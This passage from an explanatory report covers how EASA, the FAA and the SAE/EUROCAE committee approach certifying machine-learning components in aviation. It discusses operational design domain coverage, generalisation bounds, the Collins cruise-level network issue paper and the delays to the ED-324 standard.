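The steps also leave gaps that developers have to fill themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a method for one of them, how to get from the trustworthiness analysis to AI assurance. Developers first describe how people will use the system and under what conditions, then break its job into functions and derive the operational design domain of the learned part from the results. The paper demonstrates the method on a collision-avoidance system.

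### Covering the operational design domain

The operational design domain serves much of the purpose that traceability serves for conventional software. Developers can't trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that the input was within conditions they had tested. This only helps if the tests leave no dangerous gaps.

EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). For the runway detector, one box might hold images taken 3 to 4 kilometres from the runway, at a certain approach angle and in a certain range of brightness. The team would count the images in each box and check that the model behaves steadily there.

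Dividing each of five conditions into ten ranges gives 10⁵, or 100,000, boxes. A million images would average ten per box. With ten conditions there are 10¹⁰ boxes, and the same million images could reach at most one in 10,000. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle.

Developers can reduce the number of combinations by removing impossible ones, such as bright sunlight at midnight in most of the world. They can also argue that some conditions don't interact, and test lens dirt separately from runway width, for example. But each of these arguments needs its own evidence, because an unexpected interaction is one of the faults the tests should find.

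The boxes also cover only the conditions that someone thought to list. They would not have revealed the green LED that ADIMA's developers overlooked, because if "type of green LED" is not a listed condition, no empty box shows that it is missing.

### What is a generalisation bound?

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalization bounds". A developer can get one kind of bound from a test. Suppose the team runs the finished detector on n independent images that it did not use in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives 95% confidence that

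true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 images, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the detector misses the runway in 2% of the test images, the team can claim that the detector misses no more than 3.2% in general. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of one in 100,000 would take 15 billion.

The other kind of bound comes from theory and needs no separate test set. It limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new inputs. The simplest version depends on M, the number of different models that training could have produced:

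gap ≤ √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n),

where n is now the number of training images. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With a million training images, the formula allows a gap of 333 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, and MLEAP, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, looked for practical methods.

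Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. Both kinds of bound assume that the images seen in service come from the same distribution as the images used to calculate the bound. If the team collected most of its images in summer, a bound of 3.2% is not reliable for images of snow. Assurance under LM-04 is therefore only as strong as the evidence for DM-08.

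### No learned items at level A or B

EASA acknowledges that developers can't check every behaviour of a learned system, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The agency aims to limit and manage the uncertainty, partly by keeping learned models out of functions where failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as initially accepting only applications in which no learned item has an assurance level (IDAL) of A or B.

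This limit excludes the stall-warning system in the earlier example. It would allow ADIMA to identify lamps for cabin lighting but not for emergency lighting. EASA applies the limit even when the network is a small part of a larger system. The draft industry standard, ED-324, has the same limit.

The limit excludes the cases in which testing is hopeless. Learning assurance matters most at level C, where developers still have to assure low-level requirements and a failure-free test on one machine would still take decades.

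EASA kept some form of limit in the NPA. It told Halldale that the proposal works by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", but did not name the level. It is less clear whether Proposed Issue 03 keeps a limit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* mentions strict limits for off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, but no general exclusion of levels A and B. EASA's June announcement and its September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators don't mention such an exclusion either.

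Proposed Issue 03 does contain an idea that could affect the limit, called *net safety benefit*. Safety assessments traditionally count the harm a system could do when it fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, as the blog post describes it, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one for a system that makes flying safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum, and a special board would judge each case. If levels A and B remain excluded, the reduction might bring a level B item down to C, where EASA would consider a learned model.

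This idea is reasonable for a system that adds protection where none exists, such as a detector that warns pilots of aircraft they haven't seen. It is harder to defend where a learned model would replace equipment that already works. It is also hard to reconcile with EASA's statement that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", unless the agency means the safety of the whole operation and not the evidence for each component.

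### No learning in service

EASA told Halldale that certified systems also may not learn continuously during operation. Developers must train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change, while operators monitor the system for falling performance.

The rule against learning in flight exists because all the evidence from the W-shaped process concerns one set of weights, and a model that changes its weights in flight is no longer the model the developer tested. Adding reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 need not change this rule, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installation.

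The drawback is that the system improves more slowly. If an airport changes its lighting and the detector starts missing runways, the developer has to collect images, retrain the model and repeat the affected checks before installing the correction.

### No numerical pass marks

EASA requires applicants to measure performance, generalisation and coverage, but it does not set the values they must reach. Applicants define the metrics, propose the targets and must persuade EASA that they are good enough. By contrast, a rule such as § 25.1309 comes with a maximum probability for each severity of failure.

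A single numerical target would not suit every use, because a tool that helps mechanics find corrosion and a detector that helps pilots find a runway need different targets. A network's error rate is also difficult to convert into the failure rate that a safety assessment needs, because the failure rate depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the runway detector misses 3.2% of images and analyses ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten in a row would be 0.032¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If they all came from one cause, such as faded runway markings, the detector would miss all ten whenever that cause was present, or 3.2% of the time.

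Without pass marks, developers still can't know before they start how many images to collect or how tight a bound to aim for. Two companies with similar products could also agree on different targets with EASA, and neither would necessarily know what the other had to show.

### Has EASA approved anything yet?

Developers can seek approval before the rules are in place. Like the FAA, EASA can write special conditions for a novel design and settle the details with the applicant in a *certification review item*, its counterpart to the FAA's issue paper. EASA states in Issue 02 that it may use the concept paper in this way. An objective such as LM-04 can therefore become a condition of approval for one project, even though it has no legal force in general.

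In 2023, EASA reported in its roadmap that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers have since applied, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

EASA's forecasts for the first approval have moved. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois reported that Guillaume Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, said the framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named the likely candidates as a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Soudain as saying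 a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026.

There is no clear sign that any of these approvals happened. In its September 2026 paper, EASA lists its recent work on AI, including guidance, draft rules and research, but no approved product. It says the industry is "already" exploring the use of AI to help aircrew. The first approval is probably late, although EASA could have approved a single piece of equipment without much publicity.

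### Objections from pilots, industry and researchers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical work, given the current state of the technology. This position conflicts with the framework's Level 2, at which a system can act automatically while a person supervises.

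EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design should help operators understand a system's limits and step in safely. That is plausible for a taxiing aircraft, which a pilot can stop, but less convincing for a decision the system makes in the last seconds before landing, when the pilot may have no time to notice and correct a mistake.

The pilots' association also considers a "black box" unsuitable if people can't understand or track how it reaches its decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude most large neural networks. EASA has chosen a weaker test. Developers must give each audience enough information for its task and add other protections where they can't explain the model. The pilots are also concerned about who owns the data they generate in flight, and want manufacturers to use it only with the pilots' collective consent.

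Companies may worry more about cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that the framework may require significant investment. It also reports that aviation businesses are assessing whether the framework will slow development or affect their competitive position. The W-shaped process adds a lot of data work to the existing software and hardware standards, and the lack of pass marks makes that work hard to budget for.

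*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neither the NPA nor ED-324 contains a structural test for whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. EASA requires evidence that the data and the checks cover the operational design domain, but a reviewer has no equivalent way to tell whether the developer left something out of the description of that domain.

As of September 2026, EASA had not answered the formal comments on the NPA, and its rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

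## How does the US regulator approve machine learning without rules for it?

The FAA approves machine learning one product at a time. It has written no rules for learned models, so it negotiates with each applicant over what evidence would show that the product is safe, and plans to draw general guidance from the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this "applications-first", in contrast to EASA's standards-first approach. The FAA's best-documented result so far is an agreement about a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

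### How an issue paper works

The FAA can approve machine learning without specific rules for it because existing rules such as § 25.1309 state an outcome and leave the method open. An issue paper records how one applicant will show that its design achieves that outcome. It typically describes the problem, the FAA's position and the applicant's position, and ends with a conclusion both can follow.

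The FAA's advisory circular on the procedure, *Issue Paper Process* (2014), covers new and modified aircraft designs, replacement parts and equipment approved under a *Technical Standard Order* (TSO). A TSO is a minimum performance standard for one type of equipment. A company with a TSO authorisation may manufacture that equipment, but installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval.

A developer of conventional software can cite DO-178C in its plan. No accepted standard covers the learned part of a neural network, so the issue paper has to supply the equivalent for that project. At the conference panel Evans reported on, Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, said the regulations contain a "skeleton key". They repeatedly allow an applicant to show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", meaning the head of the FAA.

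### The principles of the 2024 roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains how the agency intends to use this freedom. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA released it quietly at a meeting of specialists on 24 July 2024. Four of the roadmap's seven principles directly concern approval.

The FAA works within its existing processes. It expects its current regulations to be adequate for learned models, as they were when software first entered aircraft. It does not expect its software and hardware guidance to be adequate, because nobody can trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements. It therefore splits the problem into two steps. First, it treats the trained model as a mathematical function and assesses whether that function is good enough. Second, it checks whether the program on the aircraft computes the function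 correctly, which it regards as entirely traditional engineering.

The FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep learning in flight. A developer may collect data in service and use it to train a better version of a learned system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. For learning systems, the FAA thinks it may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. In 2024 it expected this to remain a research topic for more than three years. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told the panel that he hopes for an approach between the two, in which developers could update models periodically without full recertification. Regulators and industry have yet to define how that would work.

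The FAA wants early projects to start at low criticality, with functions whose failure would have minor effects or aircraft for which society accepts more risk. On an airliner, level D means an advisory or similarly harmless function. But on a small drone, the FAA considers that level D may suit even a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

The FAA plans to use industry consensus standards as committees complete them. It has reservations about the draft standard for machine learning, which it thinks focuses more on the development process than on the finished model.

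### What has the FAA published since?

Under the roadmap, the FAA planned to draft a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing what the agency and applicants should discuss, both by the end of 2024. In early 2026 it planned to publish *certification position papers*, which would turn the lessons of several issue papers into stable policy for one kind of use. Advisory circulars would follow at an unspecified date.

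The FAA does not appear to have published any of these documents, or a second version of the roadmap, by early December 2026. Its web page for draft policy, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, listed nothing on 28 September 2026. The agency may have unreleased drafts. Head (2025) reported in The Air Current that the FAA was preparing an Automation Framework, with principles and definitions for approving highly automated aircraft of all types. That would help developers describe a system, but it might not cover how to test a neural network.

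### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function advises pilots on the best cruising altitude. Thin air at high altitude causes less drag, but a heavy aircraft can't fly efficiently at the highest levels. The best altitude therefore tends to rise as the aircraft burns fuel, and it can also change with the wind.

A conventional program could estimate the fuel needed at each possible altitude and choose the altitude that needs the least. As an invented example, comparing 20 altitudes over 300 minutes of simulated flight, with 200 arithmetic operations per minute, would take 20 × 300 × 200 = 1.2 million operations for one recommendation. A network with five inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output needs 5 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,216 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly one five-hundredth as many operations. This difference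 illustrates why Collins could replace a computationally intensive algorithm with a compact network. Aircraft computers are slow by modern standards and often run several functions at once.

The FAA lists this kind of use first among three it wants to study, and describes it as an efficient way to solve equations too tedious to solve in real time. The other two involve recognising features in images and perceiving the surroundings.

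Collins chose the function because it was modest. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that it "wasn't a new capability" and that the company wanted to test the certification path.

The function has assurance level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. A poor recommendation would normally waste fuel or give the crew extra work rejecting it. But an aircraft that climbs too high for its weight has little margin above a stall, so the crew or another system must be able to recognise an altitude the aircraft can't safely reach. Level D would be harder to justify if pilots came to accept every recommendation without checking it.

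Collins opened the process with a white paper. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the paper covered:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how the company collected and selected it, and the training procedure, including tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

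Ford said that Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year. They agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper establishes how the new kinds of evidence can satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements for this network. It applies to several TSOs, so Collins need not reopen the question for each type of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax its demands.

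An approved issue paper is an agreement about evidence, and the finished equipment still needs an authorisation. Neither Ford's remarks nor the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions an aircraft flying with the function. Both accounts also come at least partly from the applicant, since Darren Cofer, who co-wrote the paper, works at Collins.

### Does the precedent help with functions that control the aircraft?

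The RCL agreement shows that the FAA will accept a neural network under its existing regulations, and that the two sides can agree on evidence about data and performance. It is much less useful to a company that wants a network to move an airliner's control surfaces.

One reason is that, at assurance level D, Collins did not have to find replacements for low-level requirements and structural coverage. A developer at level C would need a substitute for both. At level A, it would also have to argue that dangerous errors are extremely rare, which no practical amount of testing can show.

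The task was also unusually easy to test. When a network imitates an existing algorithm, engineers can run the slower algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for any combination of inputs, so they can produce as many test cases as they like and measure the network's error exactly. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such reference. People have to label the images, and nobody can generate every combination of weather, lighting and worn paint.

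A pilot has minutes to consider a change of cruising altitude, but may have less than a second to notice and correct a wrong movement of the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. For a function that leaves the pilot so little time, the developer would need an automatic safeguard or much stronger evidence about the network.

The precedent could carry over more easily to networks that solve the same type of problem at the same level, such as estimating remaining range or suggesting a fuel-saving speed. It might also help with control functions on small drones, where the FAA is open to level D.

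### The FAA's six characteristics of a trained model

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The table applies each characteristic to a cruise-level function. Its requirements are illustrative and do not come from Collins or the FAA. "Reference" means the altitude the slow algorithm would choose.

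| Characteristic | What it describes | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | On the modelling data, 99% of outputs are within 300 feet of the reference |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Inside the domain, the function never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's limit for its weight; outside it, the function displays "no recommendation" |
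| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | On flights not used in training, the average difference from the reference is at most 200 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Tests show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of outputs in the domain are within 500 feet of the reference |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in aircraft weight changes the output by at most 300 feet |
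| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers all valid inputs | Every achievable combination of ranges of weight, distance, wind, temperature and speed contains at least ten examples |

The confidence requirement is easy to turn into a test. If only 99% of outputs were within tolerance, the chance that n independent test cases would all pass would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 passes without a failure are enough. A 99.9% requirement takes 2,995 passes. A computer with the slow algorithm could run either test quickly. The cases must represent the flights the aircraft will make, or the result will be weak evidence of how the system performs in service.

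The illustrative sensitivity requirement makes sense only for the output before rounding. Aircraft cruising in the same direction usually use levels 2,000 feet apart, so the function has to round its answer to one of these levels. Near the midpoint between two levels, a tiny change in the aircraft's weight can move the displayed recommendation by 2,000 feet even if the network is working perfectly.

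With ten ranges for each input, meeting the data completeness requirement takes up to a million examples, as many as in the earlier calculation for runway images. That is manageable when a program supplies the answers, but would be a very large project if people had to label each example.

The FAA describes a network's output as intended when the input is inside the operational design domain and unintended when it is outside, which is narrower than the usual idea of unintended behaviour. The faulty stall-warning network from the earlier example gives no warning at 26 degrees, where it is supposed to work. Under the FAA's description this would count as intended behaviour, so a different characteristic would have to expose the fault. Data completeness could do so, because the training examples stopped at 23 degrees. Average error might not, because aircraft rarely reach such angles and they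 would contribute little to the average.

The characteristics suit the FAA's preference for judging the finished model. They specify what to measure but, like EASA's objectives, don't set passing thresholds. The applicant still has to connect each measurement to the safety assessment.

### The case for approving one product at a time

The FAA argues that nobody yet knows what evidence to require for every machine-learning application, and that a single guideline might not be feasible. A network that imitates an equation needs different tests from one that recognises runways. If regulators wrote detailed rules first, they could impose work that does little for safety or miss the faults that matter. Real projects let them check their ideas. Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years at the FAA, told the panel that the agency wants industry to help teach it through such projects.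 This is practical because the companies have most of the expertise, but it also means that the FAA learns partly from the firms it has to judge.

The method also needs no new powers. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, used commercial aviation as a test case and found that the FAA's existing powers are generally sufficient for it to govern AI.

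Manufacturers support the same approach. The Aerospace Industries Association, the US trade body, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that systems performing equivalent functions should meet the same safety requirements, whether or not they use machine learning. It considers current certification largely suitable for learned models and wants regulators to add rules or means of compliance only where they find gaps. It also wants them to start with lower-risk uses and to assess a model's role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself.

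The principle is sound for safety targets. If a failure of stall warning is hazardous, passengers face the same danger whether the fault is in a network or in conventional code, so the same limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour should apply. But sharing a limit does not mean both designs can use the same evidence. The FAA acknowledges this on its *Technical Discipline* page, where it states that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The association's exception for genuine gaps therefore covers much of the issue.

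The association also considers bias and discrimination outside the remit of aviation regulators. The FAA takes a similar view but makes an exception where bias affects safety. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnicities than others. The developer would have to show that the system works for all pilots.

### The case against it

Other companies can't easily learn from the agreements. The FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2025) covers topics that may require an issue paper, such as 3D-printed parts, but the agency does not routinely publish the papers because they often contain an applicant's confidential information. A competitor can find out that Collins agreed a method of compliance for RCL and roughly what it submitted, but not how accurate the network had to be.

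Under the FAA's roadmap, projects can end in special conditions that inform later applicants. The FAA publishes special conditions, but the RCL agreement took the form of an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Collins's engineer, recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI.

In *ASA Comments on Draft Issue Papers Advisory Circular* (2010), the Aviation Suppliers Association, a trade body, also argued that if issue papers set new standards, the FAA is legally required to treat them as proposed rules and invite public comment. An issue paper that settles a method for one applicant is not formally a new rule, and another applicant can propose a different method. But the first agreement may still shape what FAA staff expect from the next company, which had no chance to comment on it.

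Negotiating each project separately also takes time. Collins, a large supplier with long experience of certification, needed more than a year for a function it had chosen for its simplicity. A small company with a harder problem could need much longer and would have less idea of the cost. The FAA wrote in 2024 that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. An agreement with the FAA doesn't bind EASA, so a company that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

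The FAA sometimes turns repeated decisions into rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, reported in June that the agency had proposed adding frequently used approvals to its standards for large aeroplanes. The FAA needs enough similar cases to do this, and machine learning has few.

Congress may push the FAA to move faster. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Congress was still considering the bill in August 2026. The House text, published in February, also calls for "stable policy" on subjects that issue papers commonly address (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to a summary of the Senate version by Congress.wiki (2026), tighter deadlines could strain FAA staff, and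 more delegation to industry could weaken oversight. The bill concerns the certification of aircraft, engines and propellers, so it might not do much for equipment that companies get approved through TSOs, as Collins did.

The most serious weakness is at the higher assurance levels. Starting with low-risk functions produces experience with data, test methods and documentation, but a hundred approvals at level D would not show how to find a dangerous error that occurs once in ten million hours. In 2024 the FAA thought methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029 if government and industry did focused research together. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), one such study, sets out an approach to assuring a level A system for aligning an aircraft with the runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial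 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Until the FAA accepts such methods, a company can propose a learned flight-control function for an airliner in an issue paper, but it would have to develop most of the evidence itself.

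## Why is there still no common industry standard?

The FAA and EASA expect industry to write a standard for machine learning that they can accept as a means of compliance, as they accepted DO-178C for software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. The document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft on 5 December 2026.

### Seven years of drafts

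SAE International (2019) announced G-34, its half of the committee, during the Paris Airshow in June 2019. EUROCAE's half is Working Group 114. The members come from companies, universities and regulators, and EUROCAE (2025) names Françoise Triboulet of EASA among them.

The committee began with the Statement of Concerns about existing standards. It had six months to write the report, according to the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, but SAE International issued its edition in April 2021, 22 months after the committee started.

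The standard has gone through at least seven drafts. SAE Update (2024) describes a meeting in Brazil in December 2023, when the committee had reached draft 5B. About 40 members attended in person and more than 100 joined online, and the magazine reports that they made "excellent progress" in resolving conflicting views.

Many disagreements remained when SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026, so it had to settle about eight comments every working day. EUROCAE also invited public comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and received another large set.

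The expected publication date has moved repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gives the second quarter of 2025 for a first public version. By mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, and in August the committee told the FAA to expect publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026.

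EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026 as the target date. The working group next meets on 7 December, 24 days before the target. EUROCAE's governing council also has to approve publication, so another delay is quite possible.

The document's title has also changed, from "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI" in the 2025 consultation to "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning" on EUROCAE's page now. The new title is more accurate, because the first release covers only some kinds of machine learning and a committee can't grant certification approval.

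Safety standards are normally slow to develop. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) warned that reaching consensus could take many years, as it did for DO-178C and ARP4754A. Machine learning adds a circular problem, because a good standard records what has worked on real projects, but companies are reluctant to start those projects without a standard.

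### What does the draft contain?

The draft adds a layer between ARP4754B, which applies at system level, and DO-178C and DO-254, which apply at item level. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the draft to DO-297, which adds a similar layer for aircraft computers that run several functions at once.

The new layer deals with the machine learning constituent. The committee distinguishes two categories:

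- **A constituent that contains several items.** A runway detector might use one program to prepare the camera images and a separate chip to run the network.
- **A constituent that is part of one item.** A small network that recommends cruising altitudes might be a few hundred lines inside a much larger program.

Developers follow a separate *machine learning development lifecycle* for the constituent, which applies learning assurance in a W-shaped process much like EASA's. Verification covers the datasets and the data processing as well as the trained model, so a batch of wrongly labelled images counts as an error in the product itself.

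*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* follows an interim version of this process for a camera system. The developers start with the operational design domain of the whole system, derive a more specific one for the constituent, and use it to define the input dataset. They then design a model that meets the constituent's requirements. After training, they turn the model into one or more *model item descriptions*, which engineers implement on the target hardware.

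The last step lets engineers trace their code to a description of the trained model that includes its weights, so they can use DO-178C and DO-254 without changing either standard. The evidence that the weights are adequate has to come from the constituent's lifecycle.

### Why must developers check fidelity above item level?

After integration, engineers have to check that the installed model is faithful to the trained one, because DO-178C and DO-254 only require them to show that each item meets its own requirements.

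An invented example shows how two correct items can combine to give a wrong answer. Suppose a runway detector calculates its confidence as

confidence = 10 × (a − b),

where a program computes a and a specialised chip computes b. The requirements allow each item a rounding error of 0.01, and both pass their tests. If a is 0.01 too low and b is 0.01 too high, the confidence falls by 10 × 0.02, or 0.2. A runway that scored 0.55 in the trained model now scores 0.35. If the detector reports only runways that score above 0.5, it misses this one, although neither item has broken its requirements.

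A trained model inside a single program can have a similar problem. Its accuracy is an average over thousands of images, so a test of one function in the code doesn't measure it.

Some developers are trying to prevent these differences. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip design for neural networks and the compiler that translates models for it. The developers expect certification to require "verifiable semantic preservation", meaning evidence that the translation has not changed what the model computes. They are already taking DO-178C and DO-254 into account as they work on the compiler.

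### What will the first release leave out?

The first release covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only for models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment. If the assessment places the learned item above IDAL C, they can't use the standard.

The committee has not agreed on guidance for IDAL A or B, which Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute to a consensus process that includes the regulators. EASA has also initially excluded these levels, so a company with a level B network would gain little in Europe from a standard that covered them.

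The standard will probably matter most at level C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that developers can certify low-criticality systems within the existing framework, and Collins has since agreed with the FAA on a method for a level D network. At level C, developers still have no accepted replacement for low-level requirements and structural coverage.

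The first release also leaves out human factors and information security, which EASA includes in its framework. The committee is covering these and other subjects in separate reports. All the documents are still drafts, and EUROCAE lists the following targets.

| Document | Target date |
|---|---|
| ED-324 | 31 December 2026 |
| Human factors concerns | 31 December 2026 |
| Information security concerns | 31 December 2026 |
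| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Use cases | 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning: considerations and gaps | 30 June 2027 |

The use cases are meant to show how to apply the standard to different products. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, at about the same time as the standard. If the current dates hold, developers will work without these examples for the first six months after the standard is published.

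The committee plans to add more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue. EASA already covers reinforcement learning in its latest draft guidance, so the standard will start out narrower than the guidance it is supposed to support.

### Should regulators judge the process or the finished model?

The FAA is mainly concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers make a model and too little on the model they deploy. The agency would prefer requirements based on its six characteristics of a trained model.

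In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

The committee defended its draft in the August 2025 presentation to the FAA. It called the approach performance-based because developers set performance and data quality requirements at the system level and produce more evidence when a failure would do more harm. It also argued that a deployed model is software, which is either both correct and qualified or neither.

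That last argument doesn't resolve the FAA's concern, because a program can reproduce a trained network perfectly and still miss 3% of runways. "Correct" therefore has to mean that the error rate is acceptable, and somebody has to measure that rate on the finished model. The committee accepts this elsewhere in the presentation, where it equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds.

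The FAA's preference works well for a cruise-level function, because engineers can calculate the right answer for any input, so how they trained the network matters less. But a test of a runway detector is limited by the images it uses. If the team photographed no snow-covered runways, a reviewer would find the omission only by examining how the team collected its data.

Regulators therefore need both kinds of evidence for most camera-based systems, and the dispute is largely about how much of each to require. The FAA could resolve it by accepting the standard in an advisory circular and adding its own requirements for the deployed model. That would give companies most of the benefit of a common standard if EASA accepted the same additional evidence.

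### What does EASA want from the standard?

EASA is most concerned about timing. It needs the standard to support the aviation rules it is writing in response to the AI Act. EUROCAE reports that EASA referred to the draft standard in its first proposal, published in November 2025. Companies therefore had to comment on that proposal before they could read the final version.

The delay has done limited damage so far because EASA has not finished its rules either. If the committee publishes soon, EASA can still refer to the final text in its rules.

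Bezzecchi and colleagues list three conditions that EASA has set for recognising the standard:

- It must apply to air traffic management as well as to aircraft and their equipment.
- It must cover constituents and models from end to end.
- It must reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on several use cases and on experience from research and certification projects.

The first condition makes the committee's job harder because it has to connect its process to two sets of standards and rules. Ground software has its own standards, including ED-109A and ED-153, and the European rules for air traffic services are separate from those for aircraft design. In return, a company that makes a model for spacing aircraft on approach could use the same learning process as one that makes a runway detector.

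The third condition is hard to meet because so few certification projects have published results. Companies can contribute research prototypes, but these don't show which evidence a regulator will accept.

### What would one accepted standard save?

DO-178C shows how a common standard can work. An international committee wrote it and both the FAA and EASA accept it, so a company can prepare one set of software evidence for both regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the two regulators to accept ED-324 in the same way.

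Without a common method, a company may have to pay for evidence twice. In a hypothetical case, the evidence for the learned part of a product costs $3 million to produce, and the company expects to sell 300 units. This adds $10,000 to the cost of each unit, and a second approval that could reuse none of the evidence would raise that to $20,000. In practice the company could probably reuse its images and labels, but duplication is still especially costly per unit for products that sell in small numbers, such as helicopter equipment.

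Machine learning can make duplication worse. If a second regulator asks for better performance in fog, the developer may have to retrain the network, and then either repeat many of the first regulator's checks or maintain a separate model for each market. With conventional software, a developer can often correct one function and show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

Bezzecchi and colleagues predict that duplicated work would raise costs so much that companies would probably not use machine learning. They give no cost figures, and they work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, which would all benefit from a single approval. The prediction seems too strong for simple functions, since Collins was willing to spend more than a year agreeing on a method with the FAA alone. It is more plausible for a level C camera system that needs a large labelled dataset.

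The regulators can reduce duplication before the standard is ready. Under the US–EU Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement (BASA), each can accept the other's certification findings instead of repeating the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend using the agreement for AI systems whenever possible, and suggest that the FAA and EASA agree on common special conditions or issue papers. They also propose joint pilot projects, in which staff from both agencies would review the same product and find out early where their interpretations differ.

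The agreement is easiest to use when both regulators ask for the same evidence. If the FAA has approved a network mainly on tests of the finished model, EASA would still have reason to ask about the training data, and the applicant might need records it never kept. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore advise companies to develop learned components in a modular way, so that they can meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter.

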